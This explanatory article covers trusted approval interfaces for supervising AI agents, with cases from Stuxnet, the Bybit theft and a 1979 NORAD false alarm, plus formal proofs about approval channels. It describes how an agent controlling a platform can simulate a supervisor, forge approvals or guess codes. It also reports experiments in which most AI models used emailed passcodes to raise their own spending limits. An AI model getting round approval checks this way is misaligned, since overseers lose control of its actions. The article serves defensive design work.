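# Trusted displays and approval interfaces for supervising automated systems

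## What a trusted approval interface is

Many organisations let automated systems act alone up to a point and want a person to approve anything beyond it, such as a large payment or a change to a live database. A trusted approval interface is the display and input through which that person sees the request and answers it. It is designed to stop the system asking for approval from changing what the person sees or giving the answer itself. Banks and makers of hardware wallets (small devices that hold the keys to a cryptocurrency account) already supply such interfaces. Researchers now propose them for AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a bank account.

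A company might use an automated agent to pay its invoices and require a supervisor to approve large payments. The agent asks to pay 40,000 euros to a supplier the company knows well. The supervisor sees the supplier's name and the amount on the dashboard and approves. The queued payment order has the same amount but a different account, so the money goes to that account.

### Three questions about one payment

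The screen misrepresented the request. It showed the supplier's name, but the order listed someone else's account, and nothing on the screen revealed the mismatch.

A trusted approval interface must ensure that the request that runs is the one the supervisor approved. Suppose the screen had shown the transfer order exactly as it stood in the queue, with the right account, but the account was changed in the minute between the approval and the transfer. The display would have been accurate when the supervisor read it, but the altered order could still have run. To prevent this, the company needed to tie the approval to that particular order, so that any change to the order would leave it unapproved.

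A trusted approval interface can work perfectly and the supervisor can still misjudge what it shows. Suppose the screen correctly displays every digit of the account a payment will go to, but the account is the wrong one. The supervisor approves the payment because the amount looks right and few people know a supplier's account number by heart. The bank then pays exactly what the screen showed, and the money is lost.

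A trusted interface can ensure that the screen is accurate and that the approved action is the one that runs, but it can only help the person judge whether to approve it. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) sets out four conditions for a trustworthy approval of an AI agent's action. Trusted software must work out what to display from the action itself, never from the agent's account of it. The display must include the facts that matter for security. The display must reach the person, and the answer must come back, over a channel where the agent cannot draw over or cover the display or answer in the person's place. No other action may run under the person's consent. Weng claims only "fidelity of presentation, not comprehension". *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical treatment of human approval for agents, also leaves aside whether people read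 requests properly or merely rubber-stamp them.

This may leave out the hardest part, since an accurate display does little for a supervisor who approves everything. But a careful supervisor also needs an accurate display for checks to work. Suppose the supervisor in the example had compared the account number on the dashboard with the supplier's file. If the dashboard displayed the supplier's stored details, the numbers would have matched even though the order named another account.

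### The parties, and one request from start to finish

The *supervisor* is the person who must approve or refuse the request. The *requesting system* is the payments agent, which nobody should trust to describe its own request. The *service*, here the bank's payment system, carries out the action. The *approval interface* sits between the supervisor and the service, and is often a separate handheld device.

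Breckenridge and colleagues use almost the same parties but add the platform, which is the computer on which the agent runs. They assume that the agent controls this computer completely. They admit that this assumption is harsh, but point out that agents have already escaped their confinement through misconfigured software. A design that withstands a fully corrupted computer will also withstand a partly corrupted one. They also assume that the service is honest and executes exactly the approved action. The payment example needs that assumption too, because no display at the supervisor's end can stop the bank's own system from paying the wrong recipient.

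With a trusted interface in place, the payment would go like this:

1. The agent prepares the order and submits it to the service.
2. The service applies its rules, finds that 40,000 euros needs approval, and holds the order.
3. The service writes the held order out as an *action descriptor*, a complete record in a standard format: paying account, receiving account, amount, currency, date. It sends this record to the approval interface.
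4. The interface draws its screen from the descriptor. If it also displays the agent's explanation, it labels that text as the agent's.
5. The supervisor reads the screen, compares it with what they know about the supplier, and approves or refuses.
6. On approval, the interface signs the descriptor with a secret key that it alone holds. A digital signature is a value that software computes from a record and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if a single digit of the record has changed.
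7. The service checks the signature, compares the signed descriptor with the order it is about to run, and pays only if they match.

The supervisor now sees the other account number at step 4. If somebody changes the order after step 6, the service finds the discrepancy at step 7 and pays nothing.

Step 5 is the first step that depends on human judgment. The supervisor has to recognise that the account number shown is wrong by checking it against an independent source, such as a contract, an earlier bank statement, or a phone call to the supplier. If the company's only supplier file is one that the agent maintains, checking the number against that file proves very little.

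### What the security terms mean

In security engineering, a trusted component is one that people must rely on, whether or not it is reliable. The *trusted computing base* of a security property is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for that property to hold. One such property is that the supervisor sees the true payee. On the dashboard, this depends on the database behind the page, the programs that process the data, the web server, the browser and the operating system. If the agent writes the text on the page, it also depends on the agent. With a dedicated approval device, it depends only on the device's hardware and software and the part of the service that writes the descriptor.

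*What is a Root-of-Trust (RoT)?*, published by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes hardware security standards, calls a *root of trust* an essential, foundational security component. More exactly, it is the component that everyone must assume behaves correctly because nothing else in the system checks it. Every chain of checks ends in one. The bank can check the order against a signature, the signature against the device's key, and the key against a certificate from the device's manufacturer, but nothing in the system checks the manufacturer's own key. The supervisor's chain is much shorter, because people cannot verify a digital signature in their heads and end up assuming that whichever display they rely on is correct. In the example, that display was the dashboard, although probably nobody chose it as the root of trust.

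A *trusted path* is a channel between a person and trusted software that other software can neither imitate nor alter. It has to protect both what the person sees and what the person enters. Ledger's *Threat Model*, a page by a maker of hardware wallets, gives the reason for each. Once an attacker has access to an ordinary phone or computer, the user cannot tell whether malicious software has changed the screen or stop it from injecting keystrokes. An accurate display is of little use if the agent can press the approval button. As Breckenridge and colleagues explain, a button that only a human finger can press does not make up for a false display either, because a press carries one bit. A press shows only that the supervisor agreed to something, and the supervisor depends on the screen to know what it is.

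Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen coined the phrase *what you see is what you sign* (WYSIWYS) for European projects on legally binding digital signatures. In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues object that the phrase is wrong as it stands, because the signer signs a string of bits but sees only one of many possible representations of it, and the recipient sees another. They instead require that what the verifier sees, at any later time and on any computer, have the same meaning as what the signer saw. The two images may look different. For example, an order that arrives by fax looks worse than the original but is still the same order.

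In the payment example, a machine at the far end moves the money, so the description the supervisor reads must refer to the same payment the bank makes. A screen that shows only "the supplier" fails this requirement when the bank acts on an account number, unless something outside the agent's reach links that name to that number.

Strong cryptography does not make up for a corrupted computer. Josang and Alfayyadh stress in *Robust WYSIWYS* that a signature's security depends on the integrity of the machine that produces it as well as on the algorithm, and that a breach can wrongly impose liability on the signer. A supervisor could, for example, be held liable for a payment they never saw because it carries their valid signature.

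### Why the trusted part should be small

The argument for keeping the trusted part small is older than any of these devices. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but worried that a user might write a program to take it over. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) traced the weakness to the operating system. It had unrestricted access to memory, so every part of it had to be correct for the machine to be secure. Operating systems then had more than 100,000 instructions, and Anderson judged it virtually impossible to validate code that large and complex.

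His way out was to stop relying on the whole and to concentrate the checking in one component. The *reference monitor* is the idea of a checkpoint that compares every attempt by a running program to reach data, devices or other programs with what that program's user may reach. Anderson set three conditions for any mechanism that implements it:

- nobody can tamper with it;
- the system always invokes it;
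- it is small enough for people to analyse and test, exhaustively if necessary.

All three requirements also apply to the payment. The agent must not be able to change the software that draws the approval screen. Every payment must go through the approval step, so the agent must not have a second bank login that lets it pay without approval. Someone must also be able to establish that the trusted part is correct. Unlike a reference monitor, which looks up a permission that somebody recorded earlier, an approval interface asks a person for permission on the spot, so even a flawless interface can let a bad payment through if the person approves it.

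*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists *economy of mechanism* first among its eight design principles, which means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. Levchenko (2017) still taught it from the original page in *Principles*, a university lecture on computer security. Most software faults are found because they annoy users, but ordinary users don't try unwanted routes past a protection, so they won't notice a fault that opens one. For example, a dashboard that another program could alter would show the correct payees day after day until a program altered them, so its good record would be no evidence that it was safe from tampering. Someone has to find such faults by inspecting the software line by line, which is only practical if there isn't much of it.

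Two more of the eight principles describe the payment procedure fairly well. Saltzer and Schroeder want a mechanism to refuse by default, so that it withholds permission if it fails. In the payment procedure, an order that gets no answer stays in the queue. They also prefer a lock that needs two keys held by different people or programs, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it. The agent's request is one key and the supervisor's approval is the other, provided the agent cannot obtain both.

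Countersign, a prototype by Breckenridge and colleagues, turns an ordinary phone into the approval interface. Its core logic takes about 150 lines of code in each of the Android and iPhone apps and about 800 lines on the service's side, not counting configuration, data models and the user interface. A short app leaves its developers fewer places to make mistakes. But the app relies on the phone's operating system to keep other programs away from the approval screen. The operating system is therefore part of the trusted computing base, and it is vastly larger than the 100,000 instructions that were already too many for Anderson to verify. A dedicated device with one job comes closer to meeting Anderson's third condition, but users have to buy and carry it.

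### Dashboards and approval interfaces

A monitoring dashboard would not be useful if it were also reduced to a few hundred lines of code. It continuously summarises the state of a whole system from data that many programs collect and process. The supervisor in the example uses it to see how many invoices are open, how fast the agent works through them, and whether this month's spending looks like last month's. Showing such a broad view takes a lot of software, which changes often. Real cases of such displays showing false information are easy to find.

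An approval interface shows one request, with perhaps five lines of text, and waits for an answer. It has no charts, no history and no view of the queue. Designers can leave these out because the interface has to support only one decision, and leaving them out means there is less to inspect.

The drawback of such a sparse display is that its five lines may accurately show where 40,000 euros will go without showing whether the company owes the money. To check that, the supervisor needs the invoice, the delivery record and probably the dashboard. The supervisor can use the dashboard to help judge whether a payment makes sense, but what they approve is the payment shown on the approval interface. If the dashboard shows the known supplier and the approval interface shows an unfamiliar account, the sensible response is to refuse and find out why.

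Some problems can't be seen by reviewing requests one at a time. Breckenridge and colleagues note that an attacker could cause harm by blocking or reordering approvals that are harmless individually, and they leave that problem to the application's designer. An agent could also request four payments of 10,000 euros instead of one of 40,000. The approval screen would show each payment accurately, and each would be paid exactly as approved. The supervisor is more likely to notice the total on the dashboard, which they have less reason to trust than the approval screen.

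## Why a monitoring dashboard cannot be the root of trust

In the payment example, the dashboard misled the supervisor because it displayed the supplier's stored details instead of the order in the queue. This fault occurred at one of at least six points where a dashboard can go wrong, and the resulting screen usually looks normal.

Suppose an automated controller needs a supervisor's approval to heat a tank, and heating is safe only while the pressure inside is below 5 bar. The true pressure is 9 bar, but the dashboard shows 4 bar, so the supervisor approves.

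### From the gauge to the screen and back

The pressure shown on a dashboard starts at a *sensor*, such as a gauge on a tank. The gauge produces an electrical signal, and a calibration table converts it into bar. If somebody overwrites the table, the dashboard can show a false reading of 4 bar, and the supervisor believes the tank is safe to heat. Later checks find nothing wrong, because the reading comes from the right gauge, arrives on time and lies in the normal range.

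The *collector* is the program that reads each gauge, perhaps once a second, and passes the reading on. An altered collector could send this morning's readings with the current time attached, and the supervisor would think they were seeing the tank as it is now. The database can reject readings that are late or out of order, but only by checking timestamps that the collector supplies.

A monitoring dashboard draws its charts from a database, the *store*. If someone lowers the last hour's pressure readings in the store, the supervisor sees a flat line and concludes that the pressure has not been climbing. Software that reads the store returns whatever is there. A backup might reveal the change, but dashboards don't normally draw their charts from backups.

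A *query* selects values from the database and summarises them. It might fetch tank 3 while the supervisor is looking at the page for tank 2, or return an hourly average that hides a ten-minute peak. The supervisor would then be misled about the state of the tank, even though an audit would find every value in the database correct. An attacker could cause this fault, but so could a careless edit to the query.

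*Rendering* turns the result into a picture. If the number 9 arrives and altered software draws a green 4, no later program will catch the change. The supervisor sees only the picture, and a colleague who opens the same page to double-check will also see a green 4.

*Operator input* travels in the other direction, from the supervisor to the controller. Suppose the supervisor presses "refuse", but altered software sends an approval and displays "refused". The supervisor believes the heater is off, and their only confirmation comes from the software that changed the answer. Breckenridge and colleagues formally prove that approval through a compromised machine fails.

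The later stages can check the reading against its expected format, its usual range and the readings just before and after it, but their only information about the tank itself is the number that the earlier stages passed along. Automatic alarms usually sit at the same end of the chain as the supervisor, so a false reading of 4 doesn't trigger them either.

A system that requests approval may be able to alter what the supervisor sees without an intruder's help, using only the access it needs for its ordinary work. For example, the controller that requests approval to heat a tank may well also collect the pressure readings, and a payments agent may maintain the supplier file.

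### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malicious software that antivirus researchers found in 2010, targeted the Iranian uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Thousands of fragile, fast-spinning centrifuges processed uranium gas there, and operators monitored them on control-room screens. One screen showed each centrifuge as a dot, green if it was running and grey if a fault had cut it off from the gas. Grey dots were common enough to appear in official press photographs.

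*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two versions of Stuxnet. The earlier one raised the gas pressure in a group of centrifuges by closing the valves at both ends while gas kept flowing in. During the sabotage, the control-room screens would have shown a repeating loop of 21 seconds of sensor readings recorded beforehand. The alarm software and the plant's own control program received the same loop, and the control program kept running as normal.

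*Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec, similarly reports that the software first waited for the plant to run steadily, which could take about a month, and then took 21 snapshots one second apart. The recording therefore came from a healthy plant, and none of its readings would have looked suspicious.

The loop falsified the readings at the collector's stage. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the software also falsified them at the sensor by changing the pressure gauges' calibration, so that pressure registered as normal however high it was and the valves that should have released the excess gas never opened. He stresses that all of this happened in the industrial controllers, not in the display software. The control-room screens correctly displayed the data they received. The plant lacked the protection of a pressure reading that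 reached the control room without passing through those controllers.

The later version of Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges, which normally spin at 63,000 revolutions per minute. It raised the speed to 84,600 for fifteen minutes and, about a month later, lowered it to 120 and brought it back up over fifty minutes. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* gives the same extremes as motor frequencies of 1,410 and 2 hertz.

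The two analyses disagree about what a speed display would have shown. Symantec found that the monitoring software received a playback of earlier, normal frequencies. Langner calls this a common misconception and says that only the pressure version replayed anything. On his account, the legitimate control program stopped running and so stopped updating the speed values in the controller's memory, and a display would have kept showing the old ones. The difference matters little to a supervisor, because rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation and a frozen number would not raise suspicion.

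According to Symantec, engineers who read the program from an infected controller received a clean copy, so even a direct check would have reassured them. Symantec also found that the malware blocked a routine that probably shut the machines down safely, so operators who noticed a problem might have been unable to stop it.

The common claim that operators at Natanz saw normal readings is an inference from the code. Langner and Symantec worked from the software and published images of the plant, not from operators' accounts, and Langner could not confirm that Natanz had a display for rotor speed. There is good evidence that the code would have produced the false pressure readings. Langner published that finding in November 2010, and Symantec later verified it, according to Langner (2011).

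Stuxnet's physical effect is less certain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* reports a major problem in at least 11 of the plant's cascades (groups of 164 centrifuges) between November 2009 and late January 2010. But up to ten percent of these centrifuges broke each year anyway, and Langner acknowledges that something else could have caused the problem.

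Engineers have standard names for these failures. MITRE, a US research organisation, lists two in its catalogue of attacks on industrial control systems. *Manipulation of View* (2020) covers changes to the information that reaches operators or controllers, so the process may be in a very different state from the reported one. *Loss of View* (2020) covers a sustained or permanent loss of reporting, after which somebody has to go to the equipment and restart it or run it by hand. Operators may not notice manipulated information, whereas they can see that a screen has gone blank.

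### The Bybit theft

At Natanz, the screens showed false information while the machines ran. In the Bybit case, people approved a specific request based on false information on a screen, which is closer to a supervisor's situation.

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, kept a large reserve in a "cold" wallet, used for storage rather than daily business. At least three authorised people had to approve any transfer out of it, which they did through a web page belonging to another company, Safe. On 21 February 2025 they set out to make a routine transfer to a "warm" wallet, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*.

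In the Bybit theft, the page showed signers a legitimate transfer to the intended destination, according to Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* explains that the request they approved actually gave the thieves control of the wallet. The thieves then emptied it, stealing $1.46 billion according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*.

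The fault was in the rendering, and no later step could help. The wallet required signatures from enough authorised people, and it received them, all valid. This rule was meant to stop one careless or dishonest employee from moving the money, and it probably would have, but it did not cover the case where all the signers read the same false page.

Several approvals are worth little more than one when they all depend on the same display. In the Bybit theft, several people saw the same false transfer, which later investigations traced to a single altered page. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) had reasonably judged it likely that the attackers had compromised several signers' devices. CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability* reports Bybit's statement that its own infrastructure was intact and Safe's separate statement of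 26 February, which traced the altered page to a compromised machine. The security firms Sygnia and Verichains agreed with Safe.

The change to Safe's page affected only Bybit's wallets, according to the Wilson Center, which attributes the theft to North Korean operatives. Other Safe customers saw their own transfers correctly, so they could not have raised the alarm. The security firm Hacken dates the change to two days before the theft, and nobody noticed it in that time.

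Looking at the live page afterwards would not have helped much either. Somebody removed the altered code two minutes after the theft, Finance Magnates reported, citing Sygnia's investigation. The alteration was discovered from copies that web browsers had saved.

### The false alarm of 1979

On 9 November 1979 the warning display at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, falsely showed a mass attack by more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had mistakenly put a training tape into a NORAD computer, and the test scenario appeared on the live display. The best account is in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House papers that includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter.

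NORAD staff could not at first tell that the attack was false, and they started the procedures for a real one. The system also automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. As with Bybit's signers, agreement between those centres would not have confirmed the warning, because they all received it from one source.

Independent data exposed the error. The headquarters of the bomber and missile forces and the Pentagon's command centre received data directly from the warning sensors, not through NORAD's display. Within a minute, officials there noticed that the launch-detection satellites and the radars were working normally, yet the satellites had seen no launches and the radars had detected nothing coming from submarines. In less than six minutes, an emergency conference judged the alarm false.

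Accounts differ on how close the episode came to disaster. Brown reported that fighters had scrambled and that the president's airborne command post had taken off, but that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. In 1985 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, testified that false warnings of this period brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Brown ran the department whose system had failed and wrote within two weeks of the failure, so his reassurance deserves some caution. The accounts agree that the lack of satellite confirmation cleared the matter up.

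### Three repairs

*Signed sensor readings.* Each gauge could hold a secret key and sign every reading it sends. MITRE recommends signatures or similar codes for control messages. In the tank example, if an altered collector changed a 9 to a 4, the signature would no longer match. The collector could still send an old reading of 4 with a valid signature, unless each signed record includes a time or a running number and the receiver rejects old records. With running numbers, a 21-second loop would fail the check the first time it was replayed.

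A signature shows which device produced a value and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the value is true. A gauge with a false calibration table will sign an incorrect pressure, and someone who holds a lighter to a thermometer can produce a signed but misleading temperature reading. Some software must also check the signature and display the result. If the dashboard does this, anyone who can alter its page can make it show a "verified" tick even when the signature is invalid.

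*Append-only logs.* These are records to which a program can add entries but in which nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. The usual construction relies on a hash function, which turns any record into a short value, a kind of fingerprint, that comes out completely different if one character changes. If e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on are the entries and H is the hash function, the log computes

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

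so that each fingerprint depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it. A change to entry 40 alters h₄₀ and every fingerprint after it. Anyone who wrote down h₁₀₀ beforehand can recompute it and discover the change. If nobody outside kept a fingerprint, an attacker who controls the whole log can rewrite it from the start and the chain will look fine.

Once a log's fingerprint is stored safely elsewhere, nobody can lower the last hour's pressure readings without detection. But if the collector wrote 4 when the pressure was 9, the log will preserve the 4. The log also can't show that an entry is missing if it was never made. An agent that logs its own payments could leave one out, and the chain of fingerprints would still be unbroken. Logs mostly help after the event. In the Bybit case, investigators learned from similar records, browser copies, what the signers had seen, but the money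 was already gone.

*Separately collected telemetry* is the strongest of the three repairs, and the one that worked in 1979. Telemetry is the stream of measurements a system sends out about itself. The tank could have a second gauge with its own wiring and display, so that no single program handles both readings. If the two readings disagree, at least one is wrong and the supervisor has a reason to stop. MITRE recommends a separate channel like this for checking the data on the main one.

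Agreement between two channels proves less than disagreement, because both may share the same weakness. At Natanz, the additional pressure sensors used the same products and logic as the first ones. Langner concludes that the same trick would have worked on all of them, so their agreement would have proved nothing. The staff's hearing may have been the best independent check at the plant. Langner notes that anyone in the hall who took off their ear protection would have heard 164 centrifuges slow almost to a standstill.

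All three repairs share a limit that better engineering won't remove, because sensors and logs record what has already happened, whereas an approval concerns a future action. From an accurate reading of 4 bar, a supervisor can learn that the tank is safe to heat, but not whether the waiting command will heat it to 60 degrees or to 600. Perfect telemetry on Bybit's wallet would have shown the correct balance until the theft. The supervisor has to see the request itself to learn what it will do, so the approval screen has to come from the action descriptor.

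### If every display can be compromised

A sceptic could object that an approval device is also a computer with a screen, and can be compromised too. The Bybit case gives this objection some support. The signers had separate signing devices, but Cyfrin's *Hardware Wallet Security* (2025) says that the web page looked clean while the devices received the malicious request, and that signers who had studied the full data on them might have noticed. Few people can read a transaction in that form, so the second device did not prevent the loss.

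Any display can be compromised, and every design has a root of trust somewhere. Designers can choose how much of the system people have to trust, and whether anyone can check that part.

A rough calculation shows why it matters how many parts a display depends on. Suppose a display is accurate only if n separate parts all work correctly, and each part independently has the same small chance p of being corrupt. The chance that the display is accurate is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 percent, a device with 3 such parts is accurate about 97 percent of the time, and a dashboard with 50 parts about 61 percent. These figures are invented, and real attackers look for the weakest part rather than picking one at random. That probably makes the dashboard even less reliable, because attackers have more parts to choose from.

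Being able to check the trusted part matters at least as much. A small device is easier to examine, as Anderson argued, and the result stays valid longer. A dashboard changes whenever somebody adds a chart or a data source, so last month's examination may no longer describe it. The requesting system also doesn't need to write to the approval device's software, so a designer can deny it access. But it often has to write to the data behind the dashboard to do its job.

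Dashboards are still worth keeping because they help a supervisor notice trouble, such as a tank that is heating too fast. As a working rule, a supervisor can refuse a request because something on the dashboard looks odd, but needs more than a normal-looking dashboard to approve one. If the odd reading is false, the company loses some time.

The rule has an exception because refusing is not always safe. A dashboard can also prompt action, and MITRE warns that operators with a false view may issue commands that cause the failure they fear. If the tank display falsely shows dangerous pressure, an emergency release of gas could do real damage. An emergency command based on a dashboard is therefore a critical action and needs confirmation from a source that does not feed the dashboard. In 1979 that source was the satellites, which the officials had a few minutes to consult.

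## What an approval channel must provide

The officials in 1979 could check the warning because some of them had a connection to the sensors that bypassed NORAD's display. A supervisor who approves an agent's payments usually has no such connection. The request arrives on a computer that the agent may control, and the answer goes back through the same computer. Breckenridge and colleagues worked out which additional connections the supervisor needs before the service can rely on an approval. Their results are theorems, so they also apply to designs that nobody has built yet.

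### Four kinds of channel

The model starts with the supervisor, the platform (the agent's computer) and the service. A *channel* carries messages in one direction between two parties. The four kinds of channel differ in what an adversary can do to the messages. The adversary is the agent, or anyone who works through it.

| Channel | Can the adversary read messages? | Can the adversary forge messages? |
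|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Yes | Yes |
| Authentic | Yes | No |
| Confidential | No | Yes |
| Secure | No | No |

A notice behind locked glass is an authentic channel because only the keyholder can change it, though any passer-by can read it. A locked letterbox is a confidential channel. Strangers can't read the letters inside, but they can drop in forged ones.

On all four kinds of channel, the adversary can also delay or stop messages. A hostile platform can therefore always block a genuine approval, and a design can at best prevent false approvals from being accepted. Every channel to or from the platform counts as insecure because the agent controls what the platform sends.

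### Completeness and approval-binding

An approval protocol has three parts. *Enrol* runs once and gives the service a verification key, vk, for checking later approvals. *Approve* runs for each request m and gives the service a proof π, such as a digital signature. *Verify* takes vk, m and π and returns 1 if the proof is valid for that request, and 0 otherwise.

The model reduces the supervisor's judgment to a single external bit, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Approved(m) = 1 means the supervisor received request m and the bit was 1.

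*Completeness* requires the protocol to work when nobody interferes. If all parties follow the protocol, the adversary does nothing and the supervisor says yes to m, then

Verify(vk, m, π) = 1

*Approval-binding* requires that a valid proof never exists without an approval. For every request m* and every proof π* that the adversary can produce,

Verify(vk, m*, π*) = 1 ⇒ Approved(m*) = 1

Either requirement is easy to meet alone, since a service can be complete by accepting every request or approval-binding by refusing them all. Refusing them all would prevent the company from paying its bills.

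The adversary in this definition can open any number of requests, interleave them, and choose which ones the supervisor approves. Approval-binding therefore doesn't depend on the supervisor's good judgment. An agent that persuaded the supervisor to approve a hundred bad payments would still have no valid approval for the next one.

Approved(m) = 1 holds whether the supervisor phoned the supplier first or pressed the button without reading the request. The definition still assumes that the service is honest. It also doesn't cover repetition, so an approval of yesterday's payment is still a valid proof today unless the designers give each request a unique number.

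### Why the platform cannot carry approvals alone

Theorem 4 concerns the simplest arrangement, in which every message between the supervisor and the service passes through the platform. No protocol for this arrangement is both complete and approval-binding. The proof assumes a complete protocol and shows how a false approval gets through:

1. Take any request m that the supervisor has not approved.
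2. The agent runs a simulated supervisor on the platform. This is a program that follows the same instructions the protocol gives to the real one.
3. During enrolment, the platform passes everything meant for the supervisor to the simulated one and returns its replies to the service.
4. The agent submits m. The simulated supervisor receives the request, and the agent sets its bit to 1.
5. The service now receives exactly the messages it would have received from a real supervisor who said yes. Completeness obliges it to accept those messages, so Verify(vk, m, π) = 1.
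6. The real supervisor never received the request, so Approved(m) = 0. This violates approval-binding.

The argument holds even if the cryptography is sound and the supervisor can compute digital signatures in their head, because any secret they agreed with the service would have to pass through the platform first. Passwords have the same problem. In the proof, the simulated supervisor chooses its own password during enrolment, and the service has no earlier one to compare it with.

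A puzzle that only people can solve would show the service that a person was present, but not which payment that person meant to approve. The agent cannot copy a person as it can a program, so the simulated supervisor would fail the puzzle at step 5. But the real supervisor might solve it while looking at a harmless payment on the platform's screen, and the service would count the solution as approval of a different payment. Traditional tests for telling people from software also work less and less well against AI agents, as Breckenridge and colleagues note.

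Passcodes sent by email fail in practice when the agent can read the mailbox. In experiments by Breckenridge and colleagues, most of the AI models used such codes at least once to raise their own spending limit.

The proof closely follows one in *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* by Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer (2015). With online banking and internet voting in mind, they asked when a person can communicate securely with a remote server through a computer that an adversary controls. They represented each arrangement as a graph of parties and links, and Breckenridge and colleagues adopted this representation.

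### A code sheet handed over beforehand

Suppose the bank posts a printed sheet to the supervisor before the agent starts work. Each line lists a supplier, an amount and a random code, for example "Supplier A, 40,000 euros: 739164". To approve that payment, the supervisor types 739164 into the platform, which passes it on to the bank.

This is consistent with Theorem 4, even though the platform still carries every approval. The theorem assumes that nobody shares a secret at the start and that all communication runs through the platform. Neither assumption holds here, because the sheet came by post and gave the supervisor and the bank shared codes that the platform has never carried. The simulated supervisor has no sheet, so it can't supply the code at step 5.

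Basin and colleagues analyse a voting scheme in which the election authority sends each voter a sheet with a different random code beside each candidate, and the voter types in the code for their choice. The code doesn't reveal the chosen candidate to the voter's computer, and the computer can't switch the vote because it doesn't have the other codes. Although the sheet is only paper, they model it as a trusted device with a private link to the voter.

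They also consider a person who remembers secrets. If the person and the server share two secrets, the person can send one of them, by any route, to stand for the other. They see little practical use for this, because the computer learns the secret when the person types it, so the person can never use it again. Anybody who needed many such secrets would write them down, which amounts to a code sheet.

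The sheet protects the supervisor only if each code belongs to a particular action. Many organisations instead issue sheets of interchangeable codes. NIST, the US standards institute, calls these codes *look-up secrets*. The checking party issues them, and each works once to prove that the user has it. If the supervisor saw a harmless payment on the platform and typed the next unused code, the code would show the service that someone had the sheet, but not what that person had agreed to.

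Sheets with one code per action soon become impractical. Covering payments to ten suppliers in every whole-euro amount up to 100,000 would take a million lines, and adding a supplier would require a new sheet. Basin and colleagues prove that to send the server an authentic message of their own making, rather than one from a fixed list, a person needs a device that can both receive and send. A printed sheet cannot receive, so a larger sheet would not remove the restriction.

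### When a trusted device is enough

Breckenridge and colleagues next add a trusted device, which can keep a secret and compute signatures, and which the agent does not control. They assume as little as possible about its links to the other parties, and Theorem 7 lists the links it needs. A complete and approval-binding protocol exists exactly when both of these lines are true:

- *Supervisor's side:* the channel from device to supervisor is confidential or secure, or the channel from supervisor to device is authentic or secure.
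- *Service's side:* the channel from service to device is confidential or secure, or the channel from device to service is authentic or secure.

The device must be able to show the supervisor something the adversary can't read, or receive something from the supervisor that the adversary can't forge. It must also be able to receive a message from the service that the adversary can't read, or send the service a message that the adversary can't forge.

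Suppose the supervisor's side of the channel fails, so that the agent can read everything the device displays and forge everything the supervisor enters. The agent can then simulate the supervisor to the real device, as in Theorem 4. The device signs and the service accepts a genuine signature, although the real supervisor has approved nothing. If the service's side fails instead, the agent can simulate the device. The service then enrols the simulated device's key, and the real device plays no part in approvals.

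The theorem implies that a private display satisfies the condition on the supervisor's side even if the agent can put false requests on it, but an accurate display does not if the agent can both read it and operate the buttons.

### Approval by message and approval by code

Two procedures show why one good channel on the supervisor's side is enough. In the payment example, the order in the queue names an account ending in 81, but the supplier's account ends in 27.

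*Approval by message* uses a keypad on the device that only a person can operate:

1. The service sends the order to the platform, which displays it.
2. The supervisor types the payment they agree to, including the account number, into the device.
3. The device signs what the supervisor typed and returns the signature through the platform.
4. The service checks the signature against the order it is holding.

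The platform might display the account ending in 27 when the order is for the account ending in 81. The supervisor types the displayed number into the device, the device signs it, and the signature fails for the actual order. The device doesn't need a display for this procedure, but the supervisor has to type a lot. An account number can easily have twenty characters or more, and a database command may be far longer.

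*Approval by code* uses a display that the agent can't read:

1. The service sends the order to the device through the platform.
2. The device picks a fresh random code, stores it with the order, and displays both.
3. If the supervisor agrees, they type the order and the code into the platform, which passes them to the device.
4. The device compares them with its record and signs the order only if both match.

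Here the supervisor sees the account ending in 81 and has a chance to stop. The agent can't approve in the supervisor's place because it never sees the code. It also gains nothing by putting a false request with an invented code on the display, because that code matches no record. If the agent changes the order on its way to the device, the signature will cover the changed order and the service will reject it.

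Basin and colleagues described a similar procedure in 2015, in which the person types a message into the computer, the device displays it with a code computed from a secret key, and the person copies the code back. They also showed that to send the server a secure message, a person needs a device they can either read or type into, with a suitable route to the server. But they assumed that the device's direct links to the person and the server were secure, and that the device shared a key with the server from the start. Breckenridge and colleagues grade each link separately and start with no shared keys, so they have to explain where the keys come from.

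Most approval devices have a single confirmation button rather than a keypad. A press carries only one bit, so the device needs an accurate display, unless the display is private and the supervisor approves by code instead.

Both procedures are secure in a *symbolic* proof, which treats cryptography as perfect. The adversary in such a proof can't forge a signature and can't guess a random code. Real codes are short enough to type, and someone can guess them. Suppose the code has four digits and the device discards a request after three wrong tries. The chance of a lucky guess is then 3 in 10,000 per request, which sounds small. But the agent may open as many requests as it likes, and over 1,000 requests the chance of at least one success is

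1 − (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

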